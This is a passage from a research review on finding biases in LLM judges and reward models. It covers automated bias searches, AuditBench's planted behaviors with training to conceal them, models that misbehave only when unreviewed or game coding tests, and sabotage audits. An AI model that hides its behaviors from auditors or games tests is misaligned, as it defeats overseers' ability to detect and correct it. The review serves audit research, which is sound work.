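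Some designs address the objection more directly by using cues that should make no difference. A story doesn't become less well written because it dates from 1950, so GPT-4o's 16-point shift on LitBench is harder to defend than its 30-point shift on factual questions. An assistant's love of pasta also has no bearing on the quality of its answer. Other designs tell the judge to disregard the cue. CALM's prompt includes an instruction to ignore the assistants' names, so a judge that favors a famous name has failed to follow instructions, even if the name is evidence of quality.

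The consequence statements look like an especially clean case, because a model's fate doesn't affect whether its answer is dangerous. But consequences can reasonably change how sure a judge should be before it calls an answer unsafe. If a false alarm costs *C* and a missed danger costs *M*, the judge should raise the alarm when the probability of danger is above

*C* / (*C* + *M*)

If false alarms and missed dangers are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. If false alarms cause good models to be shut down and are three times as harmful as missed dangers, the threshold rises to 75%, and a careful judge would become more lenient. When approval means a model is released to millions of users, *M* grows and the threshold should fall. The judges mostly became more lenient in that condition too, so this defense doesn't fit the results.

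*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) measures a judge's bias on a group of pairs, such as those in which one answer is longer or comes from the judge's own family of models. It defines the bias as the gap between the judge's confidence in that answer and how often people prefer it, measured separately at different levels of confidence. By this definition, a judge could favor answers with a particular source label without being biased, provided its confidence matched how often people preferred them. If people preferred experts' answers 60% of the time, for example, a judge that was 60% confident in those answers would be unbiased, while one that was 75% confident would have a bias of 15 points. Applying the definition to source labels requires human verdicts and labels that are true. Because human preferences are the standard, a prejudice that people share would not count as a bias.

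The objection has not been settled for citations. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that their citations were invented and sometimes implausible, so disfavoring answers that include them may be sound judgment. Settling it would take a test with real sources, only some of which support the answer.

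## Searching automatically for biases nobody has listed

Each test so far started with a feature that researchers suspected of biasing judges, such as length or a famous name. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) observe in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* that most research on judges has likewise studied a small set of biases that researchers chose by hand.

Researchers took many of these suspected biases from psychologists' descriptions of people, including CALM's "bandwagon" and "compassion fade". They found others by reading a judge's mistakes, as when o3-mini praised the heading without checking its claim. Others came from training runs in which a model learned to give answers that a flawed judge scored highly but people didn't want.

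All of these methods could easily miss a bias that has no human counterpart and doesn't appear in a judge's explanations. In 2026, several groups tried having language models propose candidate biases instead.

### How BiasScope works

Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BiasScope*, automated the whole cycle of suspecting a bias and testing it. Their search, which they published in February, starts from seven known biases, all of them also on CALM's list: length, position, authority, famous model names, overlooked fallacies, emotional tone and claims that an answer is a revised version. A second model, called the teacher, does most of the work. In the main experiments the teacher was Qwen2.5-72B, and the judges were seven open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each round has six steps:

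1. The teacher takes pairs of answers from RewardBench and rewrites the worse answer in each pair to display one bias, picked at random from the list.
2. The judge compares the answers and explains its choices. The software keeps the pairs that the judge got wrong.
3. The judge explains each wrong choice again in more depth.
4. The teacher reads these explanations and, where it thinks a bias caused the mistake, names and defines that bias.
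5. The teacher compares the new biases with the existing list and merges those that look alike.
6. For each remaining candidate, the teacher rewrites the wrong answer in all 620 pairs of the full JudgeBench. If the judge makes more mistakes on the rewritten pairs than on the originals, the candidate joins the list for the next round.

Explanations are unreliable evidence of what caused a verdict, but here they only suggest candidate biases, and the test in step 6 doesn't depend on them. The second explanation raised the number of accepted biases only from 25 to 27 for one judge and from 43 to 48 for another.

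In at most four rounds, the search accepted between 14 biases (for Qwen3-8B) and 48 (for Qwen2.5-1.5B). Rewriting the wrong answers to display the accepted biases raised the judges' error rates on JudgeBench by 6.9 percentage points on average, and by 11.1 points on the mathematics questions.

From smallest to largest, the three Qwen2.5 judges had 48, 27 and 19 accepted biases. Lai and colleagues conclude that stronger judges are less affected by bias. However, a weaker judge also makes more mistakes, and each mistake gives the teacher another chance to propose a bias.

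### Testing the acceptance rule

BiasScope accepts a candidate bias if the judge's error rate rises at all. Any rewrite will change some verdicts, because the judge is reading different text. If a candidate has no real effect, these changes should raise the error rate about as often as they lower it, so roughly half of such candidates would join the list.

The appendix gives the procedure as pseudocode with the same condition and adds no significance test. Lai and colleagues also don't report how many candidates the condition filtered out.

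The appendix gives detailed results for one judge, Qwen3-8B. The table lists the judge's 14 accepted biases in order of the increase in error rate. The error rate on the original pairs varies slightly because Lai and colleagues remeasured it in each round.

| Accepted bias | Error rate, original pairs | Error rate, rewritten pairs | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elaboration | 36.7% | 46.8% | 10.1 |
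| Educational | 36.6% | 46.7% | 10.1 |
| Accuracy | 36.7% | 46.4% | 9.7 |
| Educational value | 36.7% | 45.7% | 9.0 |
| Explanation | 36.7% | 45.1% | 8.4 |
| Length | 36.7% | 43.5% | 6.8 |
| Confirmation | 36.6% | 42.7% | 6.1 |
| Information | 36.7% | 42.3% | 5.6 |
| Actionable information | 36.6% | 41.8% | 5.2 |
| Numerical | 37.1% | 41.3% | 4.2 |
| Formatting | 36.6% | 40.5% | 3.9 |
| Action | 36.7% | 40.5% | 3.8 |
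| Stereotype | 36.7% | 37.5% | 0.8 |
| Moral licensing | 36.7% | 37.1% | 0.4 |

The last two look like noise. An increase of 0.4 points is two or three pairs out of 620, and in later rounds the judge's error rate on the original pairs was also 37.1%.

Chance can't easily explain the other twelve. Suppose a rewrite with no real effect changed whether the judge was right on one pair in five, or 124 pairs, with each change equally likely to go either way. The number of errors would typically shift by √124, or about 11 pairs, which is 1.8 points. These twelve increases are all more than twice that. The weak rule therefore seems to have accepted a few false biases for this judge, not half the list. It could have accepted more false biases for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had 48 accepted biases but an average increase of only 4.5 points.

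The average increases are also somewhat inflated, because they are computed on the same pairs used to select the candidates. Discarding every candidate that lowered the error rate leaves a positive average even if no candidate had any real effect. Under the assumption above, that average would be about 1.4 points.

Several of the 14 accepted biases also overlap with each other, and one of them, length, was already on the starting list. Elaboration, educational, educational value, explanation, information and accuracy bias are all defined largely as a preference for detailed or precise-looking answers. The teacher should have merged most of these. The definition of "numerical bias" covers both favoring incorrect numerical results and making errors in calculations, and the second is not a preference.

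### Whether the teacher's edits are fair

The list for Qwen2.5-1.5B includes two pairs of opposite biases: complexity and simplification, and novelty and familiarity. A judge could favor complex answers to some questions and simple answers to others. But opposite biases would also appear on the list if almost any rewrite by a stronger model made a wrong answer more convincing.

This is a real possibility because the teacher is told to keep the final answer word for word but also to aim for clarity, logical flow and persuasiveness.

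A rewrite might accidentally correct the wrong answer, so Lai and colleagues used a separate model to check whether the two answers in each pair agreed. The answers agreed in 6.6% of the original pairs and 8.5% of the rewritten ones, a difference too small to explain most of the increases.

The second was length. On RewardBench, the rewritten answers were about a third longer than the originals, and the error rate of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 24.9% to 46.4%. When Lai and colleagues truncated the rewritten answers to about the length of the originals, the error rate fell to 27.9%. For Mistral 7B, the three figures were 34.7%, 54.7% and 36.1%. Truncation therefore removed roughly nine-tenths of the increase. Lai and colleagues emphasize the remaining increase, which averages 2.2 points, as evidence that length isn't the whole cause. Truncating an answer also damages it, so the experiment can't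 show how much of the effect was due to length.

Lai and colleagues did not test persuasiveness separately. Llama's error rate on JudgeBench was 47.7% with a 20-billion-parameter teacher and 53.8% with a 120-billion-parameter teacher from the same family. They take this increase as a sign that better teachers uncover more genuine biases, but a better writer would also argue more convincingly for a wrong answer.

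On JudgeBench, the rewritten answer is nearly always still wrong, so a judge that switches to it has made a mistake, even if the answer reads well. BiasScope therefore gives good evidence that rewriting can mislead these judges, but weaker evidence that the named bias is the reason. A simple control would be to have the teacher also rewrite each wrong answer without being given a bias, and then subtract the errors those rewrites cause.

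### JudgeBench-Pro

Lai and colleagues also used ten of the biases they found in Qwen2.5-1.5B to build a harder benchmark. They made ten rewritten versions of each JudgeBench pair, 6,200 in all, and kept the 1,341 on which another model, Qwen3-32B, chose the wrong answer whichever answer came first. Four researchers then checked these pairs and removed the 163 in which the two answers agreed, leaving 1,178.

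GPT-4o's error rate on this benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro, was 74.7%, compared with 36.7% on JudgeBench. Kimi K2's rose from 27.4% to 56.0% and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 23.4% to 47.5%. The best of the five judges, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6, went from 11.9% to 20.4%. The average increase was 25.9 percentage points. The search used none of these judges, so the edits that mislead a very small model apparently mislead much larger ones too.

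The size of the increase is harder to interpret, because the benchmark contains only pairs that Qwen3-32B got wrong. Many of these may have been difficult before the rewriting. If GPT-4o tends to get the same questions wrong as Qwen3-32B, its error rate would be higher on the selected pairs even if the rewriting had no effect. Running the five judges on the unedited versions of the same 1,178 pairs would separate the effect of the rewriting from the effect of the selection.

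### A stricter search, on applicants

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) use a much stricter test. They studied models that make decisions about people, not models that grade answers, so their results are not direct evidence about judges. The method could also work on judges, since it only needs inputs to edit and a decision to observe.

The software sorts the inputs, such as job applications, into ten groups by similarity and takes three from each. A language model reads these 30 inputs, but not the decisions of the model under study, and proposes features that might affect those decisions. For each feature, it writes instructions for adding the feature to an input and for removing it. Each input then has one version with the feature and one without, and the model under study decides on both.

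Another model checks whether the edits changed anything besides the intended feature. This check removed 42% of the proposed features, which suggests that automatic edits often change more than intended.

Only applications on which the two decisions differ count as evidence. Let *b* be the number accepted only in the positive version and *c* the number accepted only in the negative version. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses

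(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

which is large when the changes go mostly in one direction. Arcuschin and colleagues then apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of features tested. With 40 features, a result needs a p-value below 0.00125, and the chance of even one false positive among all 40 stays below 5%. If 100 decisions changed, they would have to split at least 67 to 33. BiasScope's rule would accept a split of 51 to 49.

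Finally, the search drops any feature that the model's written reasoning gives as a reason in more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. This removes even strong influences, because the aim is to find ones that the written reasoning leaves out.

Arcuschin and colleagues ran the search on hiring, loan approval and university admissions. The seven models were GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and two versions of Gemma 3. The search found again the preferences for female and minority applicants that earlier researchers had identified by hand in hiring. It also found some that were new:

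- QwQ-32B accepted 4.0 percentage points more job applicants when their résumés showed stronger Spanish, though the job description didn't mention languages.
- Both Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash approved more loans for applicants who appeared proficient in English, by 2.1 to 4.8 points.
- Both Gemma models approved more loans when the application had a formal tone, by 3.3 and 4.4 points.

The reported 95% confidence interval excludes zero for only 67% of the detected biases, which is odd because every one of them passed a stricter test. The intervals were probably calculated as if the two acceptance rates came from different applications, which would make the intervals too wide.

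The search also gave fairly stable results. Five runs on loan approval with Gemma 3 12B all found a gender preference, four found the preference for English proficiency, and no two runs found opposite biases. The search detected 85% of the hidden biases the researchers had planted to test it.

### Searches on reward models

Reward models suit this kind of search because they output a number, which can reveal small changes that a choice between two answers would hide. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) searched Skywork-V2-8B, which topped a leading benchmark for reward models at the time. A language model reads sampled answers with their scores and proposes features that might raise a score. Other models then write versions of each answer with and without the feature. A feature counts as a bias if the reward model scores versions with it higher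 on average and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, usually prefers versions without it. The software keeps the most promising features, generates variations of them and repeats the process.

The strangest result was that the reward model gave higher scores to answers with triple spaces between words when the question was about the assistant's political opinions. The search found this by accident, after a typo in one sampled answer led the model to propose spelling mistakes as a feature. Spelling mistakes lowered the score, and the next variation, repeated words, lowered it further. The variation after that was extra spacing, which raised the score.

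A more worrying bias appeared when users asked about events that never happened. Adding invented details to the answer raised the score by 2.52 points on average, but Claude preferred the version with those details only 15.6% of the time.

Wang and colleagues corrected for multiple tests, checked the surviving features by hand, and then tested the remaining 17 on new questions. Ten passed this last test for both the reward model and Claude. Its threshold was strict, so some of the other seven may be real, but losing that many after careful selection suggests that BiasScope's list would also shrink on new data.

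*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) trains a model to propose possible biases. This explainer receives two answers, along with which one scored higher, and writes short descriptions of what the reward model may have rewarded. To check a description, another model adds the described behavior to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. If the description is right, the first edit should raise that answer's score and the second should lower the other's. The explainer then learns to favor the kinds of descriptions that pass both tests.

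In one example, the user asked for the solution to 2*v* − 24 + 26 = 0, which is *v* = −1. The reward model RM-Mistral-7B scored two wrong answers, giving 4.8 to one that set out its steps and reached 24, and 2.4 to one that just stated 4. Removing the steps from the first answer lowered its score by 3.6 points.

On new pairs, between 38% and 48% of the trained explainers' descriptions passed both tests, depending on the explainer and the reward model. This is better than guessing: if any change in the right direction counts as a pass, a description unrelated to the score would pass both tests about a quarter of the time.

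To look for biases, He and colleagues took 50 pairs of answers scored by RM-Mistral-7B and had the explainer describe each one. After filtering the descriptions with these edits and grouping the survivors, they had six candidate mechanisms:

- padding
- polished or technical wording
- repeating the user's own context
- adding uses nobody asked about
- more assertive wording
- precise statements of uncertainty

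Padding has long been suspected of swaying judges, but the last is less familiar. In the paper's example, adding "roughly 80–90% confidence" makes an answer more impressive, though nothing in the question supports that figure.

The search found just six mechanisms in 50 pairs, and He and colleagues call them only potential biases. A language model helped decide which ones had little to do with quality. Some of those decisions are debatable, since repeating a user's constraints can show that the answer took them into account. The explainer's training data also included collections of known tricks for raising scores, so this search drew partly on earlier lists too.

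The retraining results are better evidence that the mechanisms matter. He et al. added the mechanisms to the worse answers in existing preference data and trained the reward model to keep preferring the better answers. RM-Mistral-7B's score on JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark for biased judging, rose from 69.0 to 74.5, compared with 70.1 after training on the same amount of ordinary preference data.

### Finding patterns without editing anything

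All of these searches depend on a language model to propose possible biases. Wedgwood and colleagues instead looked for biases in 27,734 existing pairs of answers that GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had judged. An embedding model turned each answer into a list of numbers, and a sparse autoencoder (a small network that describes its input with a few active features) learned 32 features of the differences between answers. A language model then described each feature after reading the five pairs in which that feature was strongest. Eighteen of the descriptions also held for other pairs.

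All three judges favored answers about concrete structures and measurable processes over answers that stressed flexibility or uncertainty, while people tended to prefer the latter. Nobody edited the answers, so this is a correlation, and the more concrete answers may also have been better in other ways.

The results on legal advice need more caution. Wedgwood and colleagues report that GPT-5.1 disfavors answers that point to outside resources, while Reddit users rated such answers highly. But GPT-5.1 agreed with the users on only about 30% of the legal-advice pairs, compared with roughly 70% on the main dataset. Guessing would give 50%. Agreement of 30% could mean that the model and the users judge legal advice very differently, but reversing the human labels would also turn 70% agreement into 30%.

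### What a search can't count

Automated search adds candidate biases that nobody had planned to test, such as triple spaces and Spanish fluency. It doesn't show how many biases remain unfound, because none of these methods determines how many there are in total.

BiasScope found fewer new biases in each round, and Lai and colleagues suggest that the search was gradually running out of biases it could discover. The decline may only mean that the teacher was proposing fewer new candidates. Lai and colleagues also ran a single round on different amounts of data from one dataset. The search accepted 12 biases for Mistral 7B with a quarter of the data and 27 with all of it, so the count evidently depends on the search as well as on the judge.

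The biases a search finds also depend on its starting point and test questions. When Lai and colleagues started from gender, race and other social biases, one round found hardly any social biases. They suggest that judges are largely unaffected by such biases, but the search used JudgeBench, whose questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code seldom involve a person's gender or race.

Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't test for a bias that the proposing model doesn't suggest. Their results tables also use "n.s." both for a feature that failed the test and for one that the search never proposed for that model, so readers can't tell whether the model was tested for that bias.

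The overlap between two independent searches can be used to estimate how many biases exist in total, just as ecologists estimate an animal population by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. If each search found 20 biases and 10 were the same, the estimated total would be 20 × 20 / 10 = 40. But two language models trained on similar text will tend to propose the same biases, which would make the overlap large and the estimate too low. The estimate would also leave out any bias that neither model could propose.

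Wedgwood and colleagues roughly measured how much their features leave unexplained by using them to predict each judge's verdicts. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The 32 features of the most interpretable method scored between 0.61 and 0.66. A network trained directly on the verdicts scored between 0.81 and 0.84, but at most six of its 32 features had a reliable description. Much of what predicts the verdicts therefore remains unidentified. Some of it is surely quality, which a judge should reward, and we can't tell from the scores how much is bias.

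## Finding behaviors that were planted on purpose

Nobody knows how many natural biases a judge has, so some researchers train a known behavior into a model. They then give the model to an auditor who doesn't know what the behavior is, and count how often the auditor identifies it.

The largest experiment of this kind used chat models, not judges. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere built a collection of altered models and an automated investigator to examine them (*AuditBench*, 2026).

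### How AuditBench works

The collection has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviors. Some behaviors, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation, while others appear only in particular circumstances. One model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. Another is skeptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turns to specific legislation.

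Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behavior in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that showed the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents about a fictional model, PRISM-4, and the behavior evaluators had observed in it. During the audit, every model received a prompt identifying it as PRISM-4.

Many of the models readily admitted their behavior when asked, which would have made the audit too easy. The researchers therefore trained them not to, again in two ways. The weaker training had a model imitate answers with the admission edited out. The stronger training also used the original admissions as examples of what to avoid. Fourteen behaviors, two ways of planting and two kinds of concealment training make 56 models. All 56 still showed their behavior more strongly than the original Llama.

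The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, the small Anthropic model that nearly always chose the second summary on SummEval. It can write system prompts, send messages and hold long conversations with the altered model. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses about the planted behavior, and another language model decides whether any is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigator 16 times on each altered model with each of 13 sets of tools, or 896 times per set.

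### What the tools added

The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat alone. The table shows the overall success rates for this and several other sets of tools.

| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from an auxiliary model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with prompts from an auxiliary model | 53.2% |
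| Continuing a given opening of an answer, with prompts from an auxiliary model | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three techniques without the auxiliary model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of 50 conversations from Petri, an automatic auditing program | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all behavioral. Each gets the altered model to write something other than a normal reply, because its training to hide the planted behavior may not apply there. The auxiliary model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, and the investigator receives all the results at once. The same techniques added nothing without the auxiliary model's help.

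However, the 58.0% depends heavily on how the researchers planted the behavior. On models trained on documents, raw text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs after the weaker concealment training and 82.6% after the stronger. The overall figure therefore implies an average of only about 31% on models trained on conversations, probably no more than a few points above ordinary chat. The gap may arise because a model trained on documents about its own behavior can reproduce parts of them when it continues raw text. Judges mostly pick up their biases from examples of preferred answers, not from thousands of documents describing those biases, so the 31% is probably the better guide for them.

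The usefulness of the inspection tools, which read or change the model's activations, also depended on how the model was trained. On models trained on documents with the weaker concealment training, the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on conversations with the same concealment training, the rate stayed at about 34%. After the stronger concealment training, the investigator did 3.5 to 3.8 points worse with these tools than without them. This is surprising because that training was designed to counter prompts, not inspection of the activations.

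Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models, all with the weaker concealment training. The overall results include those 12, so the tools may look slightly better than they would on new models. There are only 14 behaviors, so a different selection could change the averages, and the order of the three best tools is uncertain.

### Which behaviors the investigator missed

The investigator's success rate averaged 35.5% but varied widely between behaviors. It reliably found flattery, self-promotion and attempts to make the user emotionally attached, because the models showed them in ordinary replies. It found a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but found deference to mistaken users in only 17 of 64, and rarely found the favoritism toward Anthropic researchers. Running the same investigator again would therefore mostly find the same behaviors.

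Different tools helped with different behaviors. With the Petri summaries, the investigator found deference in 41 of 64 runs and the animal-welfare behavior in 37. It found the favoritism toward Anthropic by having the altered model write the user's messages. The model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the investigator then tested how the model treated people from different laboratories. With the auxiliary model's help, this method revealed the favoritism in 15 of 16 runs on the model trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the one trained on conversations. Both models had the weaker concealment training.

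Testers can also miss behaviors that appear only in some circumstances. Wang and colleagues, whose search found the preference for triple spaces, tested the same reward model for seven kinds of formatting. On a broad mix of questions, it favored only bold text. On requests for everyday how-to guides, it strongly favored lists as well, which a tester using only the broad mix would have missed.

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) propose a test that doesn't require the auditor to know the circumstances that trigger a behavior. They briefly train a model on open examples of the suspected behavior, adjusting only a small, random share of the trainable weights. A model that already shows the behavior in some hidden setting should learn to show it everywhere more quickly than one that doesn't.

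Kane and colleagues tried this on five models that misbehaved only when the prompt implied that nobody would review the answers. Ten prompting attacks, with 100 replies each, could not distinguish these models from harmless controls, but training 5% of the parameters could. The auditor still has to suspect the right behavior, and they did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit. It might suit tests of judges, though, because a tester often suspects a cue without knowing on which questions it affects the judge.

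### Evidence that the investigator didn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues also evaluated their tools without the investigator, by having a language model check whether each tool's output pointed toward the planted behavior. Some tools produced good evidence but didn't raise the investigator's success rate. They call this the "tool-to-agent gap" and give three reasons for it.

First, the investigator often didn't use the tools it had. It never tried raw text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it without the auxiliary model. When it could choose the opening words of the tested model's answer, it often chose words that the model would probably have written anyway.

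Tools can also distract investigators. Those that read the Petri summaries questioned the altered model about a third as often as those with ordinary chat. In half of these runs, they used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that had nothing to do with the planted behavior. The honesty tool made models claim faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed those false leads.

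Finally, evidence is easier to recognize when one already knows the answer. One model writes code that passes the tests without solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder applied to its activations showed features related to the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behavior. Behavioral evidence can also be misread. The Petri summaries described a model whose enthusiasm rose over a conversation, which the investigator mistook for sycophancy.

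This gap matters especially for inspection, because a researcher who already knows the bias may overestimate how useful a tool would be to someone who doesn't. A tool can also do more of the interpretation itself. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an add-on that makes altered versions of Llama describe their own planted behaviors in plain language. They trained it on hundreds of other altered versions whose behaviors they knew. With this tool, the AuditBench investigator succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool, which was behavioral, and 44% for the best earlier inspection tool. The comparison figures differ from the ones above, possibly because Sheshadri and colleagues later retrained some of their models, so the lead over the best behavioral tool might be smaller than six points.

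### How good the answer key is

A mistake in the training data shows one weakness of planted behaviors. About 11% of the examples used for the stronger concealment training ended with a user message where the model's reply should have been, so the models learned to add imaginary user messages to their answers. Sheshadri and colleagues noticed this only when they searched the investigator's transcripts for behaviors they hadn't planted. They then corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

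An investigator that reported only the imaginary messages would have been marked wrong under the answer key, even though its report was accurate. The same goes for any odd habit that Llama already had, since Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove those. The answer key can also list a planted behavior that the model barely shows. Kane and colleagues checked 13 of the smaller Qwen3-14B models that come with AuditBench, and only seven showed their planted behavior clearly enough to meet criteria set in advance. The main experiment used the Llama versions, so this doesn't directly undermine its results.

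The scoring is also generous. The investigator succeeds if one of ten guesses is right, and wrong guesses aren't penalized. A successful report can therefore contain nine false leads, and in practice someone would have to investigate all ten. Some behaviors, such as flattery, are obvious guesses, so it would help to know how often the investigator succeeds by guessing without contacting the model. *Distill to Detect* (2026) is stricter about planted preferences and counts an audit as successful only if the final report names the exact preference.

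To measure false alarms, a test also needs unaltered or harmless models. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two harmless models and three that Anthropic had trained to sabotage it. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. But nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, and five models are too few to estimate an error rate.

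The success rates also depend on the language model that judges whether a guess matches the planted behavior. If it accepts vague guesses, the rates are too high. It evidently doesn't accept everything, since "sycophancy" didn't count for the model with rising enthusiasm, but a person would need to check a sample of its decisions.

A stronger investigator might find much more than Claude Haiku 4.5 did. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviors added by brief extra training may be easier to find than ones that develop more gradually. The experiment can't show which of these opposing effects is larger.

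### Planting a bias in a judge

No one seems to have built a counterpart of AuditBench for judges, in which an investigator has to find many planted biases. A few smaller experiments come close.

*Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (2024) added a preference for longer answers or a certain format to a chosen share of a judge's training data. The test data reversed this pattern by giving the favored feature to the worse answers. Judges that wrote out their reasons picked up less of the bias. The experiment measured how easily a judge learns a bias, but it did not test whether anyone could find the bias without knowing what it was.

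Wang and colleagues tested their search for biases by injecting artificial ones and checking how many it recovered. They report that the results supported the method. Because the search needs only the reward model's inputs and outputs, this test is the closest equivalent to a behavioral audit of a judge whose biases are known in advance.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested their search by instructing the decision-making models to follow 40 planted biases. The search had an 85% success rate, with the direction right every time, compared with 35.5% for ordinary chat in AuditBench. The narrower task may partly explain the difference. A model that only accepts or rejects an application gives the auditor one outcome to watch, and the search could compare up to 2,500 pairs of inputs for each suspected feature. A judge also gives a score or a choice, so it may be easier to audit than a chatbot. But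 planting a bias by instruction requires putting it into words, and a language model can easily propose a bias that people can easily describe.

The last experiment suggests that success on planted cases can be misleading. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) tested an audit of preference data by planting a meaningless token that was associated with the preferred items. A criterion that depended on the token appeared to predict people's preferences, scoring about 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Within groups of items alike on the suspected feature, its score fell to 0.50. The audit caught both versions of the planted token and wrongly flagged none of 112 criteria that measured real quality. But the statistical tests flagged only six of the 68 criteria in the existing records that the researchers already considered irrelevant to quality. The audit relied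 on a separate blind review to catch the rest.

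## Looking inside the judge

The inspection tools in AuditBench did little to help an investigator that didn't know what to look for. Researchers who inspect judges usually start with the easier task of looking in the judge's activations for traces of a bias that behavioral tests have already established. This can help explain how the bias affects the verdict, and sometimes how to remove it. It is less clear whether inspection has ever revealed a bias before anyone saw it in a judge's behavior.

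### Directions, probes and sparse autoencoders

Llama 3.1 8B represents each token as 4,096 numbers at each layer. Researchers often study only the last token, because by then the model has processed the whole prompt. They treat its numbers as the coordinates of a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, so each input has its own point. If adding a certain note to an answer tends to move the point the same way, that movement is a direction. Researchers estimate the direction by averaging the movement over many pairs of inputs, one with the note and one without.

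A linear probe learns a direction in a model's activations from labeled data. For example, researchers can label pairs of answers by whether people preferred the first or the second, then find the weighted sum of activations that best separates the two groups.

A successful probe shows only that the information is present. A judge's activations surely reveal which answer is longer, and a probe could detect this even if length had no effect on the verdict. To find out whether a direction matters, researchers change the activations while the judge is running. Steering adds a multiple of the direction:

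*h′* = *h* + α*v*

Here *h* is the activation, *v* is a direction of length 1, and α is the strength. The later layers then run as usual. Removal subtracts whatever the activation already contains along the direction:

*h′* = *h* − (*v* · *h*)*v*

Suppose *h* and *v* each had two numbers instead of 4,096, with *h* = (3, 2) and *v* = (1, 0). Steering with α = −2 gives (1, 2), while removal gives (0, 2).

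Unlike all of these methods, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need someone to choose the pairs or labels that define a direction. Wedgwood and colleagues used one on the text of answers, without examining the judge's activations. When trained on those activations instead, a sparse autoencoder learns many features, often tens of thousands, and rebuilds each activation from the few that are active.

### Seven cues in three open judges

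Xu and colleagues began with a behavioral test of their seven cues, using 4,500 answers to questions from nine benchmarks. Each cue had a favorable and an unfavorable version, such as a note that 92% of reviewers had found the answer helpful and a note that 87% had found it unhelpful. The table shows the average change in Llama 3.1 8B's scores, on a scale from 1 to 10. Unaltered answers averaged 5.84.

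| Cue | Favorable version | Unfavorable version |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier reviewers' opinion | −0.46 | −1.56 |
| Author's social identity | −0.19 | −0.94 |
| Inserted citation | +0.02 | −0.79 |
| Length | +0.16 | −0.60 |
| Claims about revision | +0.78 | −0.57 |
| Claimed source model | +0.01 | −0.38 |
| Tone | +0.17 | −0.07 |

The unfavorable versions lowered the score by 0.70 points on average, while the favorable ones raised it by only 0.07. The other six judges showed the same imbalance, though it was weaker in GPT-4.1. The pattern also appeared when strict instructions kept the average score for unaltered answers near 5.5, which left scores room to rise.

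Xu and colleagues conclude that judges penalize bad signs more readily than they reward good ones. The results for the notes about reviewers suggest another explanation, since even the favorable note lowered the score. If any mention of reviewers lowers an answer's score by about 1 point, praise then raises it by about 0.55 points and criticism lowers it by the same amount. Testing a neutral note, like the one in the rerun of CALM, would show how much of the drop comes from mentioning reviewers at all, regardless of their opinion.

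To find the direction for a cue, the researchers looked inside Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B. The procedure works as follows:

1. Score each answer with and without the cue, and keep the pairs in which the score moved by at least two points in the expected direction.
2. Record the last token's activations for both versions at every layer, and subtract one from the other.
3. Combine the differences into a single direction, for example by taking their median.
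4. Scale the direction to length 1, so that α alone sets the strength of the steering.

Xu and colleagues also found directions by training classifiers to separate unaltered inputs from the altered ones that had moved furthest. The directions from the two methods had a cosine similarity of 0.55 to 0.65, on a scale where identical directions score 1 and unrelated ones score near 0. A cosine of 0.6 corresponds to an angle of 53 degrees, so the directions overlap but are not the same. Xu and colleagues describe them as converging on a common axis, though they also estimate that each cue involves three to five directions.

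For the three unfavorable cues tested, adding the direction while the judge read an unaltered answer reproduced the biased scores, and subtracting it while the judge read an altered answer brought the scores back close to their original level. At least 93% of the outputs were still valid, so steering didn't simply stop the judge from working. Random directions of the same strength changed the scores at most about a tenth as much.

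Steering with a random direction is a weak control, because most directions in such a large space have little to do with anything the model computes. A stronger control is to steer with the direction for a different cue. This moved the scores 2.8 to 4.5 times as far as a random direction did, but only 40% to 50% as far as the direction for the cue being tested. The directions are therefore partly specific to each cue and partly shared across cues.

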